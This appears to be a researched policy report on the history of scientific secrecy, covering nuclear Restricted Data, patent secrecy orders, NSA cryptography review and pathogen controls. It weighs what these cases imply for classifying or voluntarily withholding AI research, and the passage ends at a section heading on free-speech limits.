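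A second attempt succeeded a year later. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. The committee released the harmless ones for publication and circulated the others to a few researchers. The government took no part. Szilard had also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, because they had not yet established their reputations.

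Breit's committee came slightly too late for one paper. On June 15 two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published their discovery of neptunium, the first step in making plutonium. They had not seen the connection with bombs. A secrecy rule that relies on discoverers' own judgment will miss some cases like this.

The lack of publications that followed also revealed the secrecy. Quist reports in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system, that a Soviet physicist noticed how few American papers on the atomic nucleus were appearing and concluded that the United States had classified the subject.

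### Did secrecy about graphite change the war?

The campaign's best-known success was keeping a measurement of graphite secret. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured neutron absorption in graphite and found that it was very low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold the result. In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German program turned to heavy water, another moderator, but never got enough of it.

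Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist makes a similar claim, which Mark and Scher quote to argue for classifying AI research.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) casts doubt on this story by recalculating the wartime results with modern data. The table gives neutron absorption in millibarns (lower is better) and the impurities as an equivalent amount of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly.

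| Graphite | Absorption as measured | Corrected | Boron equivalent, parts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens (Germany) | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX (US) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer (US) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT (US, made for the first reactor) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | 0 |

Bothe did make an error, but the Americans made the same one. Physicists worked out absorption from how far neutrons traveled through the graphite, and the answer is inversely proportional to how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Both sides used a scattering value of about 4.1 barns instead of 4.93, so Bothe's figure should have been

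9.2 × 4.1 / 4.93 ≈ 7.7

Boron in the German graphite caused most of the remaining difference from pure carbon. The Americans had found exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of every kind of coke for making steel. In February 1942 the German army acknowledged that its sample had contained boron, but judged that nobody could make purer carbon in practice.

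The Germans would therefore have learned from Fermi's figure that pure carbon works, which Werner Heisenberg had already predicted, but they would still have had no pure carbon. This argument is strong for the decision in 1942 but weaker for 1940, when an American publication might have led them to look for boron a year earlier. MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) sensibly concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons.

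Germany's own secrecy may have done as much damage. Within months of Bothe's test, Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron. But the army sent reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. Park and colleagues calculate that with Hanle's result and a slightly better scattering value, Bothe would have put pure carbon at 5.0 millibarns, close to the 4.9 used in the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb.

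Secrecy also delayed the Americans. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that restricting what researchers could tell each other had delayed the discovery that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. Without that delay, he thought, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Szilard resented the Army's rules, so he was not a neutral witness, but Quist also thinks that secretive committee chairmen probably delayed the work significantly.

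### What the Atomic Energy Act makes secret

Congress turned wartime secrecy into permanent law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The first draft would have left basic science open and restricted only technical know-how. Congress dropped the distinction because witnesses said the two ran into each other, and news of Soviet spying made strict control more attractive. The Act created *Restricted Data*, a category that covered nearly all knowledge of atomic energy. Under the version that Congress passed in 1954, Restricted Data means all data about:

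- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- how to produce special nuclear material, which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- how to use that material to produce energy.

The definition excludes anything the government has declassified. It barely changed between the 1946 and 1954 Acts, except that the 1954 text explicitly added weapon design. The rules for releasing information changed more. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the nuclear program, could declassify data only if publication would not harm "the common defense and security." The 1954 Act required it to ask whether publication posed an "undue risk" and to keep reviewing what it could release. Congress wanted American companies to build power reactors, which they couldn't do without the physics. In 1955 the AEC began giving businesses permits to see data with civilian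 uses.

The Department of Energy (DOE) has since taken over declassification. It shares the decision with the Defense Department for data mainly about the military use of weapons. The two departments can move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which, despite its name, is still classified.

Ordinary classification, which rests on the president's executive order, covers only information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or ... under the control of" the government. A company's own discovery doesn't qualify. The Atomic Energy Act has no such limit. Quist points out that a person without a security clearance could create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

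Anyone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if the person only has reason to believe the data will have that effect. The government can also ask a court to forbid a disclosure in advance. But prosecutors seldom bring charges under these provisions, partly because a trial can expose more secrets. Mark and Scher give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, who was arrested in 2008 over documents he had passed to Israel. Some of them were on nuclear weapons, but he faced espionage charges instead.

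### When the discovery is private

For years the government produced almost all nuclear knowledge, so the clause about private discoveries rarely mattered. An early exception came in 1950, when the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

Gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate the uranium used in bombs from the heavier kind, were harder to keep secret. The Atomic Energy Commission found that it would "not be too difficult" to hide a centrifuge plant, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). Dutch and West German researchers were working on centrifuges openly, and American officials worried that this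 would make their own classification irrelevant. In 1960 the United States persuaded both governments to classify the work.

In the mid-to-late 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission asked four American companies to stop their private centrifuge research, and all four complied. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer employed by a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The secrecy rules had stopped the four companies but did not stop Khan, though they may still have kept the designs from people without his access.

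The case of KMS Fusion, a private company, ended more cooperatively. According to Scienceline (2015), the physicist Keith Brueckner returned from a Soviet-organized conference in 1968 with the idea of using lasers to produce fusion energy. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wasn't interested, so he took the idea to the Defense Department and then to Keeve Siegel, an entrepreneur. Laser fusion compresses a pellet of fuel until its atoms join, and the physics overlaps with that of the hydrogen bomb. In a paper, the AEC (1970) observed that outside scientists seemed to be following the same paths as its weapons designers, and that Restricted Data rules applied to all American citizens, including those with no government sponsor.

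Brueckner told the AEC's director of classification what he was doing, and the company got approval to continue. In May 1974 the company produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, according to GAO, and then applied for government money. A former head of classification at DOE recalled that the government had considered some of the company's technology classified.

The clearest use of the doctrine came on June 26, 2001, when DOE declared parts of a privately owned process for enriching uranium with lasers to be Restricted Data. SILEX, an Australian company, had developed the process, and an American company had acquired it. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) newsletter Secrecy News, reported that the owners did not object. DOE was following a rule it had adopted in 1998 after public criticism. Under that rule,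 only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy may classify private information, personally and in writing, and the department must publish a notice of the decision.

The Federation of American Scientists called SILEX a unique case, but corrected itself after officials named KMS Fusion and another laser process as other cases. The officials also cited a 1972 notice that told anyone working on isotope separation, the step that enriches uranium, to contact the Atomic Energy Commission once a process had been demonstrated. Even under the strictest American secrecy law, this policy leaves private research on new methods open until it shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of nuclear material. Quist jokingly describes such information as classified at "adolescence" rather than at birth.

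### *The Progressive*

The government has taken only one private party to court over Restricted Data. In 1978 Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot with little scientific training, set out to learn how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, wanted to use his article to argue that secrecy prevented public debate about nuclear weapons.

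Morland had no security clearance. He read encyclopedias and other published sources, toured weapons factories with the government's permission, and interviewed scientists and employees. By comparing their answers and noticing which questions they avoided, he worked out the general principle that radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate stage containing fusion fuel.

In early 1979 an academic reader passed a draft to DOE, and the editors also sent the department a copy to check. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 26. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

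While the magazine appealed, other people found much of the same information. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described the design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to newspapers. The government got an order to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing the letter, but the *Madison Press Connection* printed it on September 16. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. No appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional.

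Suing also undermined secrecy. A reader couldn't have known whether an amateur's theory was right, but the government confirmed that at least part of it was by asking a judge to suppress it.

### How much has secrecy prevented?

Mark and Scher suggest that Restricted Data may have succeeded indirectly. They note that countries have used nuclear weapons in combat only twice, that nine states have them, and that no terrorist group is publicly known to have them. But both uses came in August 1945, a year before the Act, and the threat of retaliation explains the later restraint at least as well as secrecy does. The other two facts need closer examination because several controls were operating at once.

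One experiment tested the effect of secrecy about weapon design alone. From 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory had a few young physicists with no weapons experience try to design a bomb using only public information. Within three years they had a plutonium design that experts considered credible, but no plutonium to build it with. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had told the Senate in 1945 that the hardest task was getting the uranium or plutonium, not building the bomb afterwards.

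Secrecy has probably helped more by protecting the methods for producing fissile material. Quist says that some of the data released between 1955 and 1978 helped other countries toward weapons more than officials had expected. India's 1974 nuclear test added to the concern. The AEC had no power to reclassify what it had released, so in 1981 Congress let DOE restrict certain declassified information again. In the 1980s Iraq tried to enrich uranium with electromagnetic separators like those of the Manhattan Project, a method the United States had largely declassified.

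Many countries have had the knowledge and means to build a nuclear bomb and still don't have one. Sweden dropped its weapons program in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan gave up theirs under American pressure. Japan owns tonnes of plutonium, which international inspectors monitor. Treaties, alliances and inspections explain these cases far better than secrecy does.

No one can say exactly how much secrecy has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. It seems to have played a real but secondary role, mainly by slowing countries down while other controls did most to stop them. It has also failed against the most determined states. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with help from spies who had worked inside the Manhattan Project, when the information was most secret. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, a history of American nuclear secrecy, shows that these doubts are old. According to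 the FAS review of the book, officials in the 1940s were already asking what part information plays in making a weapon and what secrecy can accomplish.

### Who wants to classify AI research

Mark and Scher propose that publishing classified AI research carry penalties similar to those for publishing other secrets. They expect secrecy to keep methods from rogue actors and foreign rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that improved training methods are as important to protect as model weights, and that companies cannot protect them without the government.

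MIRI's 2025 draft international agreement on superintelligence goes further than classification. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban research that advances toward AI more capable than humans, or that makes limits on training harder to verify. Nobody could do this research, whereas the Atomic Energy Act lets people with clearances continue secret nuclear work so that the government can stay ahead of its rivals.

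American officials have invoked the Manhattan Project more readily than they have adopted its secrecy. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a similar program to acquire advanced AI first, and an energy secretary who in 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." Neither statement made any private finding secret. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said in 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him they could classify areas of AI mathematics as the government had once classified physics, but this claim rests on his own account of a private meeting.

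### What would count as restricted AI research?

A statute modeled on the 1954 definition might cover three kinds of information: methods that greatly reduce the computing power needed to train a frontier model, techniques for removing a model's safeguards, and test results that show how to get dangerous help from a model. The last two include much of the work of people trying to make models safer. If researchers could not tell other companies about a technique that defeats a safeguard, those companies would be slower to fix the weakness. A useful correction can easily fail to reach the person who needs it, as happened with Hanle's boron result.

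The first kind is closer to nuclear science, but it is hard to recognize. Suppose a doctoral student finds that changing the order of the training data halves the cost of training a small model. The method may not work on a large one, and neither she nor an official could tell without an expensive test. If such findings were secret from birth, she might commit a crime by discussing an ordinary result with her supervisor.

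The policy on isotope separation offers a better design. Research could stay open until someone showed that a method cut training costs by a set factor at a set scale. The developer would then have to report it. Since some improvements matter mostly at large scale, mainly companies with large clusters would have to report. But by the time a method had to be reported, the basic idea might already be published, and hundreds of employees might know the rest.

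Secrecy about such a method would also lose its value quickly. If a secret method reduces the computing needed for some capability by a factor of *k*, and outsiders' own methods improve by a factor of *f* each year, they reach the same cost after

log *k* / log *f* years

If *f* is 3, the central estimate for recent progress, a threefold saving gives a lead of one year and a tenfold saving a lead of about two. Outsiders catch up sooner if they rediscover the method. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length, in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and described how it had trained it.

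### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act when the government owned nearly all the fissile material in the country and employed most of the people who understood it. AI research, by contrast, began in the open. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and universities teach it. Many competing companies build on it, and employees who change jobs take what they know with them. If their research were classified, employees who are foreign citizens might be unable to get the clearance needed to read their own team's work.

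Foreign laboratories are a bigger obstacle. In 1960 the United States persuaded two allies to classify their centrifuge research. For AI, it would have to persuade China, whose companies publish many of their methods. MIRI's agreement does depend on China taking part, but a government would find it very hard to verify that nobody was doing forbidden research, because small experiments need only ordinary computers.

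Gibbons accepts one use of the nuclear comparison, drawing attention to how much power a technology can give a single person, whether a president or the head of an AI company. She also cites two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. This difference is a serious problem for classification. The government never sells hydrogen bombs, so buyers can't study them, but an AI company sells access to its model to millions of customers, and a competitor can train its own model on the answers without learning the secret method.

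Secrecy delayed the spread of nuclear weapons because anyone who learned how to build one still needed plutonium or enriched uranium. The corresponding barrier for AI is access to chips, and it gets lower as training gets cheaper.

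## Patents, cryptography and pathogens: secrecy orders and review before publication

Apart from the Atomic Energy Act, which covers nuclear research, US law has no general rule that makes private findings secret. In other fields, officials have used the leverage they already had over researchers, since inventors want patents, universities want grants, companies want to export, and some scientists will cooperate if asked.

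### How a secrecy order works

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application, even if she paid for the work herself. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets out these steps for a privately owned invention:

1. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks that publishing an application might harm national security, he lets the defense agencies inspect it.
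2. If one of those agencies concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the commissioner must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent.
3. The order lasts up to a year. The agency can renew it any number of times, provided it finds each time that the national interest still requires secrecy.
4. The owner can appeal to the secretary of commerce.

An inventor who violates a secrecy order can lose her patent rights and faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency seeking the order need only find that disclosure might be harmful.

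Yearly renewal is a weaker protection than it looks, because secrecy orders continue without renewal during a war or declared national emergency and for some months afterwards. Because President Truman declared an emergency in 1950, the renewal rule had no practical effect until 1979.

The inventor can claim compensation once the patent office has told her that it would otherwise grant the patent. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, an agency that cannot agree on a settlement with her may pay her up to 75 percent of the sum it considers fair, and she would have to sue for the rest. She would also have to prove her losses on a product she never had a chance to sell. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, a collection of documents on the Act, includes the case of two inventors who sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000.

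Some secrecy orders are much stricter than others. The US patent office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types. One mainly prevents illegal exports and still lets the inventor apply for patents in certain countries. Another applies the rules for classified documents, and a general order covers everything else. The office expects about five petitions a year to cancel an order and 20 to modify one or permit a disclosure, which is very few for the number of orders in force.

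The figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists (2018) and its *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's counts.

| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | In force at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 85 | 43 | 5,792 |
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |

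The Navy and the Air Force requested most of the new secrecy orders in 2024. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney, reports 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors for fiscal 2025, but doesn't cite an official source. The government has not published its current criteria for imposing them, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the orders concern AI.

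The secrecy order system needs few staff. A former patent commissioner, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), said that only a few dozen of roughly 10,000 employees work on it. It needs so few because inventors disclose their secrets to the government themselves when they apply for patents. An AI company that keeps a training method as a trade secret never files an application, so the patent office has nothing to screen. US law also lets inventors apply up to a year after publishing their own work, by which time a secrecy order would be useless.

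### What wartime secrecy did to invention

During the Second World War, under an earlier law, the government imposed secrecy orders on about one patent application in 25, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) measured the effects of the wartime orders. Gross used archives to identify 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 orders, and 6,353 of the applications under those orders had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project because its patents stayed secret after the war.

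Officials had chosen important inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing secret and open patents would be misleading. Gross instead used differences in how long applications stayed secret. The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders on November 30, 1945, so an application from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with open ones of the same year and technical class, and checked whether the difference between them depended on the filing year.

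Among inventors who had no contract with the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after this adjustment. Most of the difference came from inventions that followed three or four years later, and it then faded. So secrecy seems to have delayed further work rather than permanently suppressed the original ideas. Patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such pattern, which is evidence that secrecy itself caused the delay.

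Gross also looked at whether patent owners, mostly firms, returned to the same fields after the war. The table shows the estimated change in an owner's probability of patenting in a field if all of its wartime applications there had become secret, rather than almost none. The figures are in percentage points, relative to the early 1930s.

| Patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
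| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| No wartime research contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Wartime research contract | +12 | +9 | +3 |
| Fewer than 20 prewar patents | −67 | −65 | −40 |

The positive figures for contractors are not statistically significant. Some of the other owners may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks that many did less research, because small firms reacted more than large ones, which would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

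His evidence on commercial effects came from only one company, the chemical manufacturer Du Pont. He searched its product catalogs for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in the catalogs. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

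The orders did keep inventions out of print. New words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books and in other patents only from 1945. But tracking words in print can't detect espionage, such as when Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer, gave Soviet intelligence a proximity fuze, one of the war's most closely guarded devices, in 1944.

The difference between contractors and everyone else is probably the most useful finding for AI. Contractors had a customer and could ask permission to share secret work with military suppliers. Broad secrecy orders on AI methods would probably favor large companies with defense contracts in the same way, and discourage small companies from working in the field.

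### Cryptographers and the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Until the 1970s it had little competition from universities in cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do it.

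In 1977 the IEEE, an engineering society, received a letter warning that papers at its upcoming symposium might violate the arms export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to be an NSA employee. The agency's director later denied any attempt to suppress research, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. The government took no action, and *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the symposium went ahead, although professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would stand behind them.

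The US government has used secrecy orders to restrict cryptography. George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, received one in 1978 for an encryption device. The order came with no reasons and no mention of an appeal. Three Seattle engineers received another for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. Both cases caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew both orders within the year.

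The NSA then turned to grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, had agreed to let the NSA review cryptography proposals. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest, saying that publishing the results could seriously harm national security. The NSF funded both, but Adleman's award required him to report any findings that might need classification and to hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials decided whether to classify them. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a different clause for Rivest.

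The NSA also asked Congress for a law restricting cryptography papers, but failed to get one, as a summary in The Encryption Compendium recounts. A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel considered compulsory review, then rejected it in favor of a voluntary system in 1981. It worked like this:

- The NSA invited researchers to send it their manuscripts at the same time as they submitted them to a journal.
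- The agency returned each paper promptly with any changes it wanted, and explained them as far as it could.
- An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Neither the author nor the journal had to accept the result.

Davida, the only member to dissent, worried that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found problems in only two, which it resolved with their authors. The agency was still uneasy, because review was voluntary and a paper with a radical breakthrough could be published without it.

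The arrangement never formally became compulsory, and it lost its importance as the field grew. Businesses needed encryption, more researchers worked outside the NSA's small circle, and many saw no reason to consult the agency. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but the programmer John Gilmore received a copy and posted it on the internet.

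British government mathematicians discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography first, between 1970 and 1974, and kept them secret until 1997. Secrecy gave them a lead of only a few years, because American academics found the same methods independently.

Wallerstein doubted that the review would suit other fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as anyone. By contrast, a single AI conference, NeurIPS, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. AI researchers often post papers online before peer review, which leaves an agency no time to comment. A voluntary review for AI would be more realistic if it covered a few large developers rather than the whole field.

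### Open unless classified

The dispute soon went beyond cryptography. In 1982 engineers withdrew about 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Defense Department objected. President Reagan settled the general policy for universities in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

The White House's 1985 directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, covers federally funded fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, the government leaves such research unrestricted as far as possible and classifies it if national security requires control. Officials are therefore supposed to either classify work or let people discuss it freely. The directive makes an exception for restrictions under other statutes, so export law can still apply.

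Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021), a guide for the university's staff, explains that the policy in NSDD-189 does not cover proprietary research or industrial development. The policy therefore doesn't protect a company's unpublished work on a frontier model. But its remedy, classification, doesn't ordinarily apply to a private company's own discoveries.

### Asilomar and the power of grants

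Biologists paused their own experiments before any government asked them to. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues called on scientists to postpone certain work with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most experiments under safety precautions that increased with the estimated risk and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones, but they did not restrict publication.

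In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. An institution that takes NIH money for any recombinant DNA research must now follow the guidelines in all such research, including privately funded projects. Companies that take no NIH money don't have to follow them. Congress considered several bills in the 1970s that would have covered everyone, but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, began regulating all such work within the city in 1977.

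The NIH began relaxing its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in 1978, as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. This is a good argument for rules that an agency can change easily. The guidelines were also easier to enforce because few laboratories could do the work at first and most depended on the same funder. AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 endorsed 23 principles for developing AI safely, but no funder made following them a condition of its grants.

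### Licenses to hold pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician with ties to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Congress responded by regulating transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. After anthrax spores sent by mail killed five people in 2001, Congress also regulated possession.

A laboratory now has to register with the Federal Select Agent Program before it can hold any listed agent. Registration is in effect a license, because officials can refuse or revoke it. The FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access, and inspectors visit the laboratory. Unlike the NIH guidelines, these rules apply no matter who funds the research.

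Pathogens are in one way a better comparison for model weights than plutonium, because a small stolen sample can be grown into a large supply. A license to hold the weights of a dangerous model could borrow the background checks and inspections used for pathogens, but authorized staff would still pose a risk. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before prosecutors could charge him.

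The program controls material but not knowledge, which worked better when nobody could make a virus from a description of it. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, using a public genetic sequence and mail-ordered DNA. A published training method similarly lets someone with enough computing power produce a model without stealing one.

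### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The NIH had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

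The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the manuscripts. The board, which could only advise, recommended in December 2011 that the journals print the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. The next month, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they eventually extended to about a year.

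Redacting the papers was difficult because health officials in countries with infected birds might need the list of mutations to recognize a dangerous strain. Somebody would have had to decide who could see the full papers, send them out and stop them from leaking. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 found no practical way to do this quickly and favored full publication.

In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts, which made clearer that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. It also heard new evidence that the mutations could help with surveillance. The board then voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months. By then the early results had been discussed at a conference and copies of the manuscripts had gone to reviewers, so a redaction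 might not have kept the method secret.

The Dutch government had a stronger tool in export controls. It told Fouchier that he needed an export license to send his manuscript to *Science*, under European rules on goods and knowledge with military uses. He applied under protest and received the license in April 2012. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement, but a Dutch court upheld it in 2013. The rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but the court held that neither exemption applied, partly because Fouchier had a practical aim. In 2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, without settling whether scientists need a license to publish such work.

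The case shows how much depends on when officials intervene. The NIH could have attached conditions to the experiments before it funded them, and every option officials had after the results existed was worse than that.

### American pathogen policy since 2012

US policy moved toward review before funding. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to review funded projects on 15 pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of risky experiment. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, it paused new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Such work is often called *gain-of-function* research. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began reviewing such proposals individually.

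The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024 that was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to write that policy but missed the September 2025 deadline. The suspension remained in place, although its scope had not been fully defined.

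Trump also asked for a strategy on research that receives no federal funding, and for legislation wherever officials lacked the authority to carry out the strategy. This gap in federal authority is fifty years old, and it would be much larger for AI because private companies pay for nearly all frontier development.

### Whom each control reaches

The table applies the four ways of enforcing silence to AI research under current US law.

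| Control | Privately funded AI laboratory | American university | Researcher abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order | Only if it applies for a patent | Only if it applies for a patent | Only if they apply for a US patent |
| Funding condition | No, unless it accepts federal money | Yes, for funded work and sometimes for the whole institution | Only with a US grant, as Fouchier had |
| Voluntary review | If it agrees | If the researcher agrees | If they agree |
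| Export license | Yes, for controlled knowledge that it has not published | Rarely, because most of its research is meant for publication | Their own country's rules usually decide |

Only the export license can bind a private AI laboratory that seeks nothing from the government, and it restricts whom the laboratory may tell privately, but not what it may publish. Grants work well for universities, but universities train few frontier models. None of the four mechanisms reliably reaches a researcher in another country. To stop an American company from publishing a training method, the government would therefore need a new statute or the company's consent.

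### AI developers that withhold their own work

AI companies have often consented without being asked. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and released only a small version. It cited the risk of fake news, spam and impersonation. It then published larger versions in stages while outside researchers studied possible misuse:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters (learned numbers in the model) |
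|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

In August 2019 two graduate students released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics thought the company had exaggerated the danger to get attention. The staged release delayed access to a model of that size by at most six months, but it had few drawbacks, and OpenAI could have stopped at any stage.

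Sharing with a selected group was less successful. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on the internet. Reviewers of the flu papers had feared the same kind of leak if the papers were shared with a restricted list of readers.

Developers have since come to withhold research routinely for commercial reasons as well. In March 2023 OpenAI left GPT-4's size, design and amount of training computation out of its report on the model, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers to protect its commercial position. Leading American developers now generally sell access to their best models and publish safety test results, but keep the weights and most training methods private. Some developers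 instead withhold data from the model itself. In 2025 the makers of Evo 2, an openly available model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. Other researchers later recovered part of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on viral sequences.

Companies have a stronger motive for secrecy than the cryptographers of 1981 did, so voluntary secrecy may last longer. But that motive doesn't depend on how dangerous the information is. A company gains by hiding a cheap training method from its rivals even if the method is harmless, and by hiding a test result that would alarm its customers. Cryptographers who used the NSA's review had an outside reader and could appeal. An AI company that decides alone what to withhold has neither, and nobody outside can check whether it withheld the right things.

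## Free speech limits on licensing and secrecy

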